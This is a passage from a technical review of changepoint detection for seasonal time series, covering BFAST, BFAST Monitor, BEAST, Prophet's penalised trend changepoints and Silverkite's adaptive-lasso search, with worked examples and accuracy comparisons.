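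The opposite mistake arises when a forester estimates the seasonal pattern from data that contain a trend break. Suppose a record runs from 2000 to 2009, and felling on 1 July 2005 permanently lowers the index by 0.3. The simplest seasonal estimate averages each calendar date over the ten years. Dates in the first half of the year have four values from after the felling, and dates in the second half have five. The felling lowers the averages by 0.12 in the first half and 0.15 in the second, which creates a false seasonal difference of 0.03. That is three-quarters of the seasonal range of 0.04 in a real pine plantation discussed below.

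### Alternating between trend and season

*Detecting trend and seasonal changes in satellite image time series* (Verbesselt, Hyndman and colleagues, 2010) introduced BFAST (Breaks For Additive Seasonal and Trend), a method that looks for both kinds of break in the same series. It uses the additive model. The trend is a series of straight lines, each with its own intercept and slope, and the season is a yearly pattern that stays fixed between seasonal breaks and can change at each one. The trend and the season can break on different dates. Unlike the joined lines for global temperature, BFAST's trend lines do not have to meet, which is sensible for forest data because a forest can disappear in a day.

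To find trend breaks, BFAST needs data without the seasonal pattern, but to estimate the seasonal pattern it needs data without the trend breaks. It deals with this by alternating. It begins with a rough seasonal estimate from a standard decomposition and then repeats four steps:

1. Subtract the seasonal estimate from the data and test the remainder for any break in trend. If the test is significant, search for the number and dates of the breaks.
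2. Fit a straight line to each trend segment.
3. Subtract the fitted trend from the original data and test the remainder for any break in the seasonal pattern. If the test is significant, search for the number and dates of the breaks.
4. Fit a seasonal pattern to each seasonal segment, and return to step 1 with this better estimate.

BFAST stops when the number and dates of the breaks no longer change from one round to the next.

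The test in steps 1 and 3 is a moving-sum (MOSUM) test. It fits one model to the whole component, such as a single line through the deseasonalised data, and adds up the residuals inside a window that slides along the series. If the line fits throughout, positive and negative residuals roughly cancel in every window. After a lasting fall, the line is too high for a long stretch, so the residuals there are mostly negative and add up to a large negative sum. BFAST searches for breaks only if the sum is significant at the 5% level. It uses Bai and Perron's method for the search, chooses the number of breaks by BIC, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for each break date.

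Steps 2 and 4 use robust regression, which gives outliers less weight than least squares does. A cloud can make a forest look bare in a single image, and least squares would pull the fitted trend towards that outlier.

### Dummies or waves

The satellite data in these studies have one value every 16 days, or 23 a year. The original paper's seasonal model has a separate effect, called a seasonal dummy, for each of the 23 dates. These effects must sum to zero over the year, so each seasonal segment needs 22 coefficients.

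Later in 2010, Verbesselt, Hyndman and colleagues, in *Phenological change detection while accounting for abrupt and gradual trends*, replaced the seasonal dummies with three pairs of Fourier terms, which need only six coefficients per segment. They left out faster waves because clouds and haze account for much of the variation over three months or less. With fewer coefficients, the model needs fewer observations and fits less of the noise.

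The waves are also easier to interpret. Each sine and cosine pair is equivalent to one wave with an amplitude and a phase, so the k-th wave can be written as

a_k·sin(2πkt/23 + δ_k)

If the amplitude a_1 falls after a break, the yearly swing has become weaker. If the phase δ_1 changes by 30 degrees, the main wave has moved by about a month. With seasonal dummies, the researcher has to work this out from changes in 22 separate coefficients.

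### The minimum segment length

BFAST users must set a minimum length for each segment. Without one, BFAST could identify a few unusual observations as a new regime. Verbesselt and colleagues required two years, or 46 observations, in a record of about ten years, to avoid reporting a single odd growing season as a lasting change. For a satellite record from 1980 to 2006, they recommend a longer minimum, such as five years.

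With a minimum segment of two years, BFAST can find at most four breaks in each component of a ten-year record, and none in the first or last two years. It can find one break in a four-year record, exactly in the middle, and none in a three-year record. Two real events can also be too close together for BFAST to separate. *On the potential of BFAST for monitoring burned areas* (2019) simulated pairs of abrupt changes with a minimum segment of 23% of the record. BFAST began to find both changes only when they were at least 80 time points apart, which is three and a half years at one image every 16 days.

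Lowering the minimum segment length doesn't solve the problem for seasonal breaks. The software's default is 15% of the sample, which is about five and a half months in a three-year record. A segment from January to mid-June has no data on autumn, so no method can estimate a new yearly pattern from it. A forecaster with three years of daily sales can look for new weekly patterns and changes in trend, but has to assume the yearly pattern is constant.

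### Simulated and Australian vegetation

In the original paper's simulations, BFAST reliably found abrupt changes larger than 0.1 NDVI in series with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.07 and a seasonal amplitude of 0.1 to 0.5.

Seasonal changes were harder to detect. In a follow-up study, Verbesselt and colleagues simulated ten-year series with two seasonal changes, each a shift of 30, 51 or 69 days in the start of the growing season, and one sudden fall of 0.25 followed by a recovery. They ran 1,000 series for every combination of shift, noise and seasonal amplitude. At an amplitude of 0.1, BFAST found no seasonal changes when the noise standard deviation exceeded 0.025. It detected a 30-day shift only when the amplitude was above 0.3 and the noise was below 0.025.

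This standard of detection was lenient. Verbesselt and colleagues counted a change as detectable if the root mean squared error in the number of breaks was below 2, and a method that never reported a break would score exactly 2 on a series with two breaks. With an amplitude above 0.1 and noise below about 0.04, the typical error in the estimated dates was less than 3% of the record, or under four months. In series without a seasonal change, BFAST reported almost no false seasonal breaks.

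They then analysed satellite images of a pine plantation and the surrounding grassland in south-eastern Australia, taken between February 2000 and September 2009. Each series covers a 250-metre square. BFAST found seasonal breaks in nearly all of the grassland and almost none of the plantation. But the grassland example has a seasonal range of 0.6, while the plantation example has a range of 0.04 and noise that spans about 0.1. Judging by the simulations, BFAST could not have detected a seasonal break in the plantation, so the lack of a reported break is not evidence that the growing season there was stable.

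In the grassland example, BFAST found seasonal breaks in 2002 and 2006. After the second, the growing season starts later and the seasonal swing is smaller. A severe drought began in the area in 2006, which supports the date of that break. BFAST also found an abrupt change in the trend in 2007, followed by a gradual decline, and Verbesselt and colleagues attribute this to the drought as well. As in the first grassland example, a smaller swing can lower the average, so the two breaks may partly describe the same change. Verbesselt and colleagues had no field records of plant growth over the full period to check the results against.

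### BFAST Monitor: detection by forecasting

BFAST needs two years of data after a break, so an agency can't use it to detect a drought this month. *Near Real-Time Disturbance Detection in Terrestrial Ecosystems Using Satellite Image Time Series* (Verbesselt, Zeileis and Herold, 2011) therefore introduces BFAST Monitor, which forecasts new observations and checks whether they depart from the forecast.

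The forecast comes from a single regression with a straight-line trend and three pairs of Fourier terms, which makes eight coefficients. To set how much history to use, the method first works backwards from the last observation before the monitoring period, adding up prediction errors until the model no longer fits. It drops everything before that point. M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann proposed this procedure in 2002 for choosing a post-break window.

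BFAST Monitor then fits the regression to the stable history, extends it into the monitoring period and adds up the most recent errors:

MO(t) = (sum of the last h forecast errors) / (σ·√n)

Here n is the number of observations in the stable history, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and h is often a quarter of n. The method reports a break when MO(t), positive or negative, crosses a boundary that a stable series would cross only 5% of the time. The regression and the sum skip missing images, so they do not have to be filled in.

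In simulations, breaks could be detected once more than two new images were available, a delay of about seven weeks. A fall of 0.4 was detectable if the noise was below 0.1. Neither the seasonal amplitude nor the length of the stable history made a difference, but Verbesselt and colleagues advise against using less than two years of history because eight coefficients can't be estimated reliably from so little data.

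BFAST Monitor was tested on Somalia, where the rains were poor in autumn 2010 and failed in spring 2011. With monitoring from mid-2010, it flagged large falls in greenness in the south in early 2011. It found only severe falls, because greenness there varies a great deal from year to year. For one location, it had already discarded the earlier years of data, apparently because of a lack of rain in early 2008.

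A forecaster can also use this procedure. The backward search finds a window of recent data that fits one trend and one seasonal pattern, and extending the regression on that window gives the forecast. In their 2010 follow-up, Verbesselt and colleagues suggested making short-term forecasts from the last stable model, but they left the evaluation to later work. When the method finds a break, it has no replacement model ready. The forecaster knows that the old forecast is failing but may need to wait two years for enough data to fit a new yearly pattern.

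### An independent test

A team from Aberystwyth University and the firm Environment Systems compared BFAST, BFAST Monitor and two other methods on 151,200 simulated ten-year series in *An Evaluation and Comparison of Four Dense Time Series Change Detection Methods* (2019). They used mostly default settings and removed up to half the observations from some series. A break counted as correct if the method dated it within 96 days after an abrupt change or within a year after a seasonal one. Because a series can have both a correct break and a false one, the percentages of series with each can add up to more than 100.

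| Simulated change | BFAST correct | BFAST false break | BFAST Monitor correct | BFAST Monitor false break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 18.3% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Abrupt change in level | 81.2% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| Seasonal amplitude | 4.9% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Length of season | 2.9% | 39.4% | 28.8% | 46.1% |
| One growing season to two, or the reverse | 1.5% | 5.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |

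BFAST did well on abrupt changes in level but missed nearly all the seasonal changes. The team attributes these misses to the confusion in the grassland example. A smaller seasonal swing lowers the average, BFAST fits a trend break to the drop, and little of the change remains for the seasonal step to detect. When the length of the season changed, BFAST sometimes fitted a slope to the whole series and reported no break.

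The scoring somewhat understates how well BFAST dates breaks, because the team counted a trend break as false even if it fell on the exact day of a seasonal change. But the label matters for a forecast, because a model with a trend break in place of a seasonal change projects a lower level with the old seasonal swing.

Missing data explain part of the 18% false-break rate in series without changes. BFAST needs a complete series, so the team filled the gaps with straight lines, and false breaks became more common as the gaps increased. *Breaks for Additive Season and Trend* (Verbesselt, Masiliūnas and colleagues, 2025), the manual for the R package, describes a newer version, BFAST Lite, that skips missing values. It fits the trend and the season in one regression, searches once for dates when the coefficients change, and by default chooses the number of breaks with a criterion called LWZ,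 which is usually stricter than BIC. BFAST Lite doesn't assign a break to the trend or the season, so it can't mislabel one as BFAST does, but the user has to compare the coefficients before and after the break to see what changed.

BFAST Monitor found far more of the seasonal changes, but it also reported breaks in about 60% of series that had none, so many of its correct detections may be luck. It reports a break after a single boundary crossing, and the team restarted it after each alarm, which gave it many chances to report a false break over ten years. Removing data reduced the number of false breaks, probably because there were fewer chances.

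The team also suspected that the trend term was overfitting, and a rough calculation supports this. They fitted the model to only two years of history and placed the true change three years after that history ended. The slope, estimated from 46 observations, is so uncertain that the projected line is typically off by about one standard deviation of the noise by then. Neighbouring forecast errors share this mistake, so they add up instead of cancelling. EWMACD, the method with the best overall score, fits a seasonal pattern and no trend. It dated 76.6% of the real changes correctly, against 61.8% for BFAST and 54.7% for BFAST Monitor.

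### Seasonal data that arrive continuously

Most online detectors assume that the data have a constant mean until the change, so an ordinary summer can set off a false alarm. In *Online Changepoint Detection via Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Khamesi, Adams and colleagues (2024) avoid such false alarms without fitting a separate seasonal model. They use the fact that each value of a repeating wave follows from earlier values by a simple linear rule. In the series 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, for example, every value is minus the value two steps earlier. A trend or a more complicated cycle follows a longer rule of the same kind.

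One method fits a short rule to a window of recent values, then uses the rule to reconstruct the window from its earliest values. While the seasonal pattern continues, the reconstruction error stays about the same as the window moves forward. When the pattern changes, the window contains data from two regimes, no short rule fits both, and the error jumps. The method tracks a weighted average of the changes in this error and raises an alarm when the average leaves its normal range. It chooses the window length and the complexity of the rule during an initial period without alarms.

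In simulations with seasonal data, the method detected small changes in mean, variance and period better than competing methods. Each simulated series had a single variable and a single change. The user doesn't have to specify the type of change in advance, but the alarm doesn't identify the type either, so a forecaster would still need another method to decide whether to update the trend or the season.

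### BEAST: a probability for each date

BFAST reports one set of breaks, even if another set fits almost as well. Zhao, Wulder and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting change-point, trend, and seasonality in satellite time series data* that this is why different algorithms often give conflicting accounts of the same data. Their alternative, BEAST (Bayesian Estimator of Abrupt change, Seasonal change, and Trend), averages over many models.

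BEAST's individual models resemble BFAST's. *Detecting Structural breakpoints in natural gas and electricity wholesale prices* (2024) applies BEAST to ten European markets, using a piecewise linear trend and a season made up of a set of waves, with separate breaks in each component. BEAST evaluates many models with different numbers and dates of breaks, and gives each a probability based on how well it explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. The probability of a changepoint on a given date is the sum of the probabilities of all the models that have a changepoint on that date.

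Suppose models with a trend break in March have a total probability of 50%, models with a break in April have 30%, and models without a break have 20%. A search for the single best model reports only the March break. BEAST also shows that there is an 80% chance of a break in one of the two months, and that the date is uncertain.

A forecaster can use these weights directly. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the trend broke and growth is now 4 a day, and a 20% chance that it did not break and growth is still 10 a day. Accepting the break means using 4, which gives an expected squared error in the slope of 0.2 × 6² = 7.2. The weighted average, 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 1.2² + 0.2 × 4.8² = 5.76, which is 20% lower. The forecast's uncertainty range should also include the 20% chance that the old growth rate continues, which a method that reports only one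 set of breaks leaves out.

The gain depends on the probabilities being about right. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), a study of language models, reports that BEAST has a high false positive rate when a series has few changes. BEAST also commonly assumes independent noise, and autocorrelated noise can look like a series of breaks, as in the temperature records. Results can also differ slightly between runs because BEAST samples the possible models at random. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), researchers ran it repeatedly with different random seeds and averaged the probabilities.

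Averaging can't make up for a short record either. *Spatial changes in park visitation at the onset of the pandemic* (2022) had only two yearly cycles of visits, so it used BEAST to look for changes in the trend but not in the season. Users also often convert the probabilities back into yes-or-no decisions. *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating* (2026), which concerns faults in household heating, keeps a changepoint only if its probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold is reasonable for deciding which house to inspect, but a forecaster who used one would lose the benefit of averaging.

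Direct comparisons of BFAST and BEAST are still scarce. Laffan (2025), in *Breaks and trends in MODIS time series*, set out to compare them on satellite data from the Paroo River catchment in Australia for 2000 to 2025. According to the conference abstract, BEAST needs fewer settings and provides more diagnostics but takes more computing. The abstract does not report whether the two methods find the same breaks.

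*Inter-Comparison of Four Models for Detecting Forest Fire Disturbance* compares four models, including BFAST and Prophet. BFAST sometimes overfitted the trend, finding small changes when the researchers wanted only the major ones. Prophet's trend was too smooth for them to read breaks from it directly, so they found the three intervals in which its slope changed fastest and took the first candidate date in each.

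## Prophet: many candidate changepoints and a penalty on each

Taylor and Letham built Prophet at Facebook mainly for forecasting, whereas BFAST and BEAST were designed to date the breaks in a series, with forecasting as a possible later use. Prophet is meant for analysts who know their product well but have little training in statistics, and who need forecasts for many daily series, usually 30 to 365 days ahead. Taylor and Letham's example is the number of events that people create on Facebook each day, which has a weekly and a yearly cycle, a dip around Christmas and a change of trend in its last six months.

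Instead of searching for the best set of changepoints, Prophet lets the trend bend at many evenly spaced dates and penalises every bend.

### A trend that bends at set dates

The usual version of the trend is

g(t) = (k + a(t)ᵀδ)·t + (m + a(t)ᵀγ), with γ_j = −s_j·δ_j

Here k is the starting growth rate and m is the starting level. The candidate changepoints are the dates s_1, s_2 and so on, and δ_j is the change in the growth rate at s_j. The vector a(t) has one entry per candidate, equal to 0 before that candidate's date and 1 from then on, so a(t)ᵀδ is the sum of the changes in growth rate up to time t.

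The γ terms keep the trend from jumping at changepoints. Suppose k = 1, m = 10, and the only candidate is day 50, where the growth rate changes by δ = −0.5. Up to day 50 the trend is t + 10, which reaches 60 on that day. Afterwards the growth rate is 0.5 and γ is −50 × (−0.5) = 25, so the trend is 0.5t + 35, which also gives 60 on day 50. Without γ, the second formula would give 35 on day 50, a drop of 25. The trend equals m + kt + δ·max(0, t − 50), which is the hinge regression in another notation.

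For a series with a ceiling, such as users in a region with a limited number of people online, Prophet offers an S-shaped logistic curve instead. The analyst supplies the ceiling, and the growth rate can still change at the candidate dates.

### The penalty as a prior

To keep these bends from fitting noise, Taylor and Letham give each δ_j a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. They use the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has density proportional to exp(−|δ_j|/τ), where τ is the average size of a change under this prior.

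By default, the software reports the single most probable set of parameters, which is the set with the smallest negative log probability. If the noise is normal with variance σ², the part of this quantity that concerns the trend is

(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) + (sum of |δ_j|)/τ

Multiplying by 2σ² doesn't change which parameters are best, and it gives

sum of squared errors + (2σ²/τ)·(sum of |δ_j|)

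Prophet's trend fit is a lasso with a penalty of 2σ²/τ per unit of slope change. Halving τ or doubling the noise variance σ² doubles the penalty. As τ approaches zero, the slope changes shrink to zero and the trend becomes a single straight line. This prior doesn't restrict the starting rate k, so the line can have any slope. As τ grows, the fit approaches least squares with a slope change allowed at every candidate changepoint.

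Grafana, a monitoring product that uses Prophet, suggests setting τ between 0.001 and 0.5. According to its documentation, *Advanced forecast model configuration*, a τ that is too small leaves real trend changes in the noise term, and one that is far too large may let the trend follow the yearly cycle.

The default is 0.05. Prophet divides the series by its maximum and measures time as a fraction of the history, so this corresponds to a slope change that moves the trend by 5% of the maximum over the full length of the record. How strict this penalty is depends on how long ago the change happened. The earlier series grows by 10 a day and then by 4. With 250 days of data, a noise standard deviation of 50 and a least-squares estimate of −6 for the change in slope, the penalised estimates are as follows.

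| Days of data after the change | τ = 0.005 | τ = 0.05 (default) | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 20 | 0 | −3.6 | −5.8 |
| 30 | 0 | −5.2 | −5.9 |
| 50 | −3.4 | −5.7 | −6.0 |

These figures assume that the noise level is known, that one candidate falls exactly on the date of the change, and that all other candidates stay at zero. The evidence for a recent bend grows almost as the cube of the number of days after it, so the default penalty removes a bend completely when 10 days of data follow it and hardly alters it when 50 do.

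The default penalty often leaves a bend at an older candidate where the trend did not change. If a series grows by 10 a day throughout and day 200 is the only candidate, noise alone produces a false bend there about half of the time, although the slope usually changes by less than 0.5 a day. With 25 candidates, there is normally at least one false bend. A real change that falls between two candidates also tends to appear as a bend at each. *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026), the manual for the R version, describes a plotting function that marks only the candidates where the scaled slope changes by at least 0.01. As with other lasso methods, a user can trust the overall shape of the trend more than the list of dates.

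### No bends in the last fifth

Prophet places 25 candidate changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history, according to *Trend Changepoints*, a page of Facebook's documentation for the software. It stops there to leave enough data for projecting the trend and to avoid fitting fluctuations at the end. In a 250-day record, the candidates are eight days apart and the last one is on day 200.

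If the trend changes in the last fifth of the history, Prophet therefore can't put a changepoint at the time of the change. With three years of daily data, the last candidate changepoint is more than seven months old. With ten years it is two years old, so adding history makes the problem worse.

Prophet does use the last 20% of the data to fit the trend, but those data can only change the slope of a segment that began earlier. Peter Cotton is therefore not quite right when he writes, in a critical review on Data Science Central, that the software doesn't use them to estimate the trend.

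Suppose growth falls from 10 to 4 a day on day 220 instead of day 200. The closest point where the trend can bend is day 200. If the line before day 200 stays in place, the best-fitting slope after it is 7.4, which is between the rates for the 20 days of fast growth and the 30 days of slow growth. The fitted trend is 49 too high on day 250, the last day of data, and the forecast for 30 days later is 150 too high. Extending the old slope from the last observation would have given an error of 180, so the 30 days of slower growth improve Prophet's forecast only a little.

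A late level shift can cause a larger forecast error, because the trend can't jump. Suppose the bakery's sales are flat until day 220, when it loses a customer who bought 300 loaves a day. The best-fitting line from day 200 falls by 7.4 loaves a day, and the forecast extends that slope. Thirty days after the end of the data, the forecast is 295 loaves a day too low and still falling. That error is almost as large as if the forecast had ignored the lost customer. The analyst can avoid this by adding a step regressor that starts on the date the customer left.

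Users can change the limit, and a setting of 0.9 in the 250-day example would allow bends on days 216 and 225. But the default penalty still removes changes that are only a few days old, so an analyst who wants the forecast to react quickly also has to raise τ and accept more false bends. Users can also choose the dates themselves, such as the day of a product launch. Facebook notes that the same penalty applies to these dates, so choosing a date allows a bend there but doesn't guarantee one.

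Taylor and Letham's example shows such a delay. They forecast the Facebook events series from three points in its history, and the third forecast missed a recent change in trend. A forecast made with three more months of data captured it.

### Simulating future changes

The central forecast extends the final slope, and Prophet estimates the uncertainty range by simulating many futures in which the slope can change again. If the history has T observations and S candidates, each future day has a changepoint with probability S/T. The size of each change is drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale λ, the average of |δ_j| over all the candidates in the history. The software adds observation noise, and its default range covers the middle 80% of the results.

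A looser prior widens this range. Suppose that with a tight prior, a 250-day record has one slope change of 5 a day and 24 changes of zero. Then λ is 5/25 = 0.2. With a looser prior, the real change comes out at 6 and the other 24 candidates pick up false changes averaging 0.5, so λ is (6 + 12)/25 = 0.72. In both cases the simulation has a changepoint about every ten days. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50 and the simulated outcomes are roughly normal, the ranges are:

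| Days ahead | Spread of trend, tight prior | 80% range | Spread of trend, looser prior | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | ±65 | 30 | ±75 |
| 90 | 44 | ±85 | 157 | ±212 |

The spread here is the standard deviation of the simulated trend. The two priors give similar ranges for next month but very different ones for next quarter. Taylor and Letham consider this useful because a range that widens quickly is a sign of an overfitted trend.

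The tight prior can understate forecast risk. The history had one change of 5 in 250 days, but the simulation replaces it with 25 changes averaging 0.2 in size, which largely cancel out because their directions are random. If changes of 5 really occurred once every 250 days, the spread of the trend after 90 days would be about 155 instead of 44. The simulation reproduces the average size of the fitted changes, but forecast risk depends mostly on the largest ones.

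Taylor and Letham call it a fairly strong assumption that the trend will keep changing as often and as much as before. They do not expect exact coverage, meaning that an 80% range may contain more or less than 80% of outcomes. Facebook's *Uncertainty Intervals* says the assumption is "probably not true".

The default range also leaves out uncertainty about the seasonal pattern. To include it, the user has to set Prophet to sample many plausible sets of parameters instead of finding the best one, and sampling takes minutes instead of seconds.

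### Seasons, recent errors and short histories

Prophet describes the yearly cycle with ten pairs of Fourier terms and the weekly cycle with three, and their coefficients stay the same throughout the history. It does not look for changepoints in seasonality. Suppose the shop that began Sunday trading did so 50 days before the end of a 250-day record. Prophet's single weekly pattern averages the old and new weeks, so it captures only a fifth of the change. The forecast is about 96 items too low every Sunday and 16 too high on each of the other six days. The trend can't correct these errors, because the weekly total did not change.

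The user can correct this by hand. Facebook's *Prophet* has supported conditional seasonality since 2019, according to its changelog on GitHub. The user adds a column that marks each date as true or false, and a seasonal pattern applies only to the dates marked true. Using one weekly pattern before Sunday trading began and another afterwards would solve the shop's problem, but the user has to know the date it began.

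Prophet also does not use its latest errors when forecasting. Taylor and Letham describe their method as curve fitting, in contrast to models that represent how each value depends on earlier ones. If sales have been 100 above the fitted line for the last ten days, tomorrow's forecast is still on the line. Curve fitting does let the software handle missing values and irregular dates, and fit quickly. Because Prophet treats errors as independent, it can fit false bends to autocorrelated data, as happened with the temperature records.

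By default, Prophet fits a yearly cycle only if the data span at least two years, and a weekly cycle only if they span at least two weeks. With 18 months of shop sales, a rise towards Christmas therefore has to go into the trend or the noise. Users can switch the yearly cycle on anyway, but Taylor and Letham's first forecast, from one year of data, slightly overfitted the yearly cycle.

Prophet also places fewer candidates in short series, but still enough to let the trend bend often. Two years of monthly data contain 24 values, 19 of which fall in the first 80%, and Prophet places 18 candidates among them. Only the penalty keeps the trend from bending almost every month in that period.

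Taylor and Letham doubt that most series are long enough for analysts to choose τ by testing several values on past data. By default, the R version reserves three times the forecast horizon for the first fit, then makes a new test forecast every half horizon. Two years of daily data give nine overlapping tests of a 90-day forecast. If the series has had one changepoint in that time, these tests are weak evidence of how well a value of τ will handle the next one. Taylor and Letham instead suggest that an analyst adjust τ after looking at the fitted trend. When they wrote the paper, they had only anecdotal evidence that this improves accuracy.

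### Accuracy against simple methods

Taylor and Letham tested Prophet on only one series, Facebook events, with nine forecast dates and horizons of up to 180 days. At every horizon, its percentage error was lower than that of four automatic methods. None of the four captured the yearly cycle properly, so they all responded too strongly to the Christmas dip.

Later tests often compare Prophet with exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives more weight to recent ones, and ARIMA, which predicts each value from the latest values and errors. Unlike Prophet, both adapt to the latest data. Cotton collected several of these comparisons. The largest that he reports with figures is by Nikolaos Kourentzes, who ran Prophet on the M3 data, 3,003 series from an earlier forecasting competition. Prophet's error was almost 16% higher than that of exponential smoothing at best, and almost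 44% higher at worst. The M3 series are mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly, whereas Facebook recommends Prophet for hourly, daily or weekly data with strong seasonal cycles, so this test falls outside its recommended use.

Jung, Kim, Kwak and Park compared probabilistic methods on sales forecasts, which should suit Prophet better, but it came last on every measure, including the accuracy of its uncertainty ranges. Raising the trend scale, τ, which allows bigger slope changes, improved its forecasts, while changing the scale for seasonality had little effect. They thought this was because the patterns in the data kept changing and Prophet could follow only through its trend. This is the clearest independent evidence on the changepoint settings, and it suggests that the default τ was too strict for those series. It doesn't show that a larger τ is better elsewhere. *A comparison of short-term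 probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) considered values from 0.10 to 0.45, all above the default, but for a disease whose growth rate changed often.

Smaller tests give mixed results. *Advanced forecasting methods*, a set of notes on Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, reproduces a test that uses quarterly cement production up to 2007 to forecast the next two and a half years. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) compares methods on a financial and a retail dataset. The figures are root mean squared errors, each in the units of its dataset.

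| Data | Prophet | ARIMA | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement production | 247 | 216 | 222 (exponential smoothing) |
| Financial data | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.075 (random forest) |
| Retail demand | 0.121 | 0.274 (automatic), 0.343–0.350 (no seasonal terms) | – |

For cement, all three methods' forecasts were too high, by 161 to 175 on average, so most of the error came from a fall in production that none of them predicted. Prophet's trend changepoints gave it no advantage because they describe past changes and can't predict the next one. In the financial data, Prophet's uncertainty ranges contained every outcome, so they were too wide.

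In the retail comparison, Prophet's error was less than half that of the automatic ARIMA, but most of the ARIMA models had no seasonal terms even though the data were strongly seasonal. Cotton cites a similar case from an article by Hideaki Hayashi, in which Prophet beat an automatic ARIMA until Hayashi added the yearly cycle to the ARIMA model, which then won easily. Cotton also found that the studies favourable to Prophet usually covered only one or two series. When Prophet does well, it seems to be mostly because it includes several seasonal cycles automatically, and there is little sign that its changepoints are the reason.

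Cotton's own trials show Prophet failing at short horizons. He tested it on hospital waiting times recorded every 15 minutes, which should suit a method built for strong daily cycles, and refitted it after each new value on the latest 200 observations, about two days. Repeating the last value gave a better forecast one step ahead, but Prophet began to do better at longer horizons. In other series it extended a recent slope to implausible levels, in one case predicting 181 after a run of values between 28 and 69. It predicted negative waiting times at Newark Airport because a linear trend has no lower limit, although users can set one if they choose the logistic curve.

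### Prophet in 2026 and its successors

Prophet remains popular despite these results. The download statistics page *prophet* on pepy.tech lists 3.9 million downloads in the 30 days to early December 2026, including automated ones, and 212 million in total. The latest Python version, 1.5.0, came out on 5 October 2026. Cuong Duong maintains the R version, which had a release in January. Companies are still adding Prophet to their products. Oracle did so in its September 2025 release, as Arnulf announced in *Oracle Analytics is now offering the Prophet forecast algorithm*.

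Prophet's treatment of changepoints has hardly changed. In June 2018, Prophet added an option to move the 80% limit, and releases from then until late 2024 mostly concerned holidays, speed and installation. *Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026), which rebuilds the model in other statistical software, still gives 25 candidates as the default.

Meta's *NeuralProphet* presents a version of Prophet that can also predict from recent values of the series, so that a sudden rise in server load, for example, raises the forecast for the next few hours. This addresses Prophet's failure to use its recent errors, and it can help after a level shift because recent values already include the shift. NeuralProphet doesn't guarantee better forecasts with its default settings. The consultancy ML6 (2021) compared the two on sales data with that feature off and expected identical results, but Prophet did 3.9% better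 on average.

Vangja, another library with the same kind of additive model, doesn't simulate changepoints. When it fits a single best set of parameters, it multiplies the size of the model's past errors by √(1 + h/n), where h is the number of days ahead and n is the number of observations. In the 250-day example, with errors of about 50, its 80% range 90 days ahead is about ±75, against ±85 and ±212 from Prophet's simulation with the two priors. The range doesn't depend on how many false bends the trend contains, and it includes errors in the seasonal pattern. But it doesn't allow for a new slope change. If growth fell by 6 a day just after the forecast was made, the series would be 540 below the forecast by day 90.

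## Silverkite: detecting trend and seasonality changes before fitting the forecast

Silverkite, the main algorithm in LinkedIn's open-source forecasting library Greykite, first searches the history for changepoints, then passes their dates to a separate regression that makes the forecast. Prophet instead estimates trend changes, seasonal patterns and holiday effects in one fit. Silverkite also searches for changepoints in seasonality, which Prophet does not.

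LinkedIn changes its products constantly, and some of those changes alter users' daily or weekly habits. In *Greykite*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a new recommendation system that changes when a mobile app sends notifications, which changes the hours when people use the app.

### The search for bends

Hosseini, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems*, describe the trend search in detail. It starts by averaging the data over blocks of days, for example turning daily data into weekly data. Averaging removes or weakens short-lived features, such as the weekly cycle, that the search could mistake for small bends. The algorithm then places many candidate changepoints at equal intervals and gives each one a hinge term. The yearly cycle is too long for averaging to remove, so the regression also contains yearly Fourier terms.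 It minimises

sum over t of [ y(t) − b0 − b1·t − Σ_j δ_j·max(0, t − s_j) − yearly(t) ]² + λ·Σ_j w_j·|δ_j|

Here y(t) is the averaged series, s_j is a candidate date and δ_j is the change in slope there. The penalty applies only to the slope changes, not to the starting level, the first slope or the yearly terms. So if yearly terms and slope changes fit the data equally well, the regression uses the yearly terms.

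The weights w_j distinguish this method, the adaptive lasso, from the plain lasso. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate d_j of every slope change, and in the simplest version the weight is

w_j = 1 / |d_j|

A candidate with a larger first estimate therefore gets a lighter penalty. The table extends the earlier lasso example, in which the plain penalty moves each estimate 1 unit towards zero.

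| First estimate | Plain lasso | Adaptive lasso |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −5 | −5.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions remove the spurious 0.4, but the adaptive lasso shrinks the real change of −6 by only 0.17. Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, proposed these weights because the plain lasso biases large coefficients and, in some settings, picks the wrong variables no matter how much data there is. Zou proved that, given enough data, the adaptive version performs as well as if the analyst had known in advance which coefficients were zero. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* warns that such results can mislead about how an estimator actually behaves.

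The weights are reliable only if the first estimates are, and the coefficients of hinge terms are hard to estimate accurately. In a record of 1,000 days, the hinge terms for days 500 and 515 have a correlation above 0.999, so the data hardly distinguish a bend on one date from a bend on the other. Suppose the slope changes by −6 at a single date. If the first estimates are −5 there and −0.5 at each of two neighbouring dates, putting the whole change at the right date adds 6/5 = 1.2 to the weighted sum. Moving 1 unit of the change to a neighbouring date raises the sum to 5/5 + 1/0.5 = 3, so the lasso strongly favours a single bend. But if the first estimates are −2 at all three dates, the sum is 3 however the lasso divides the change.

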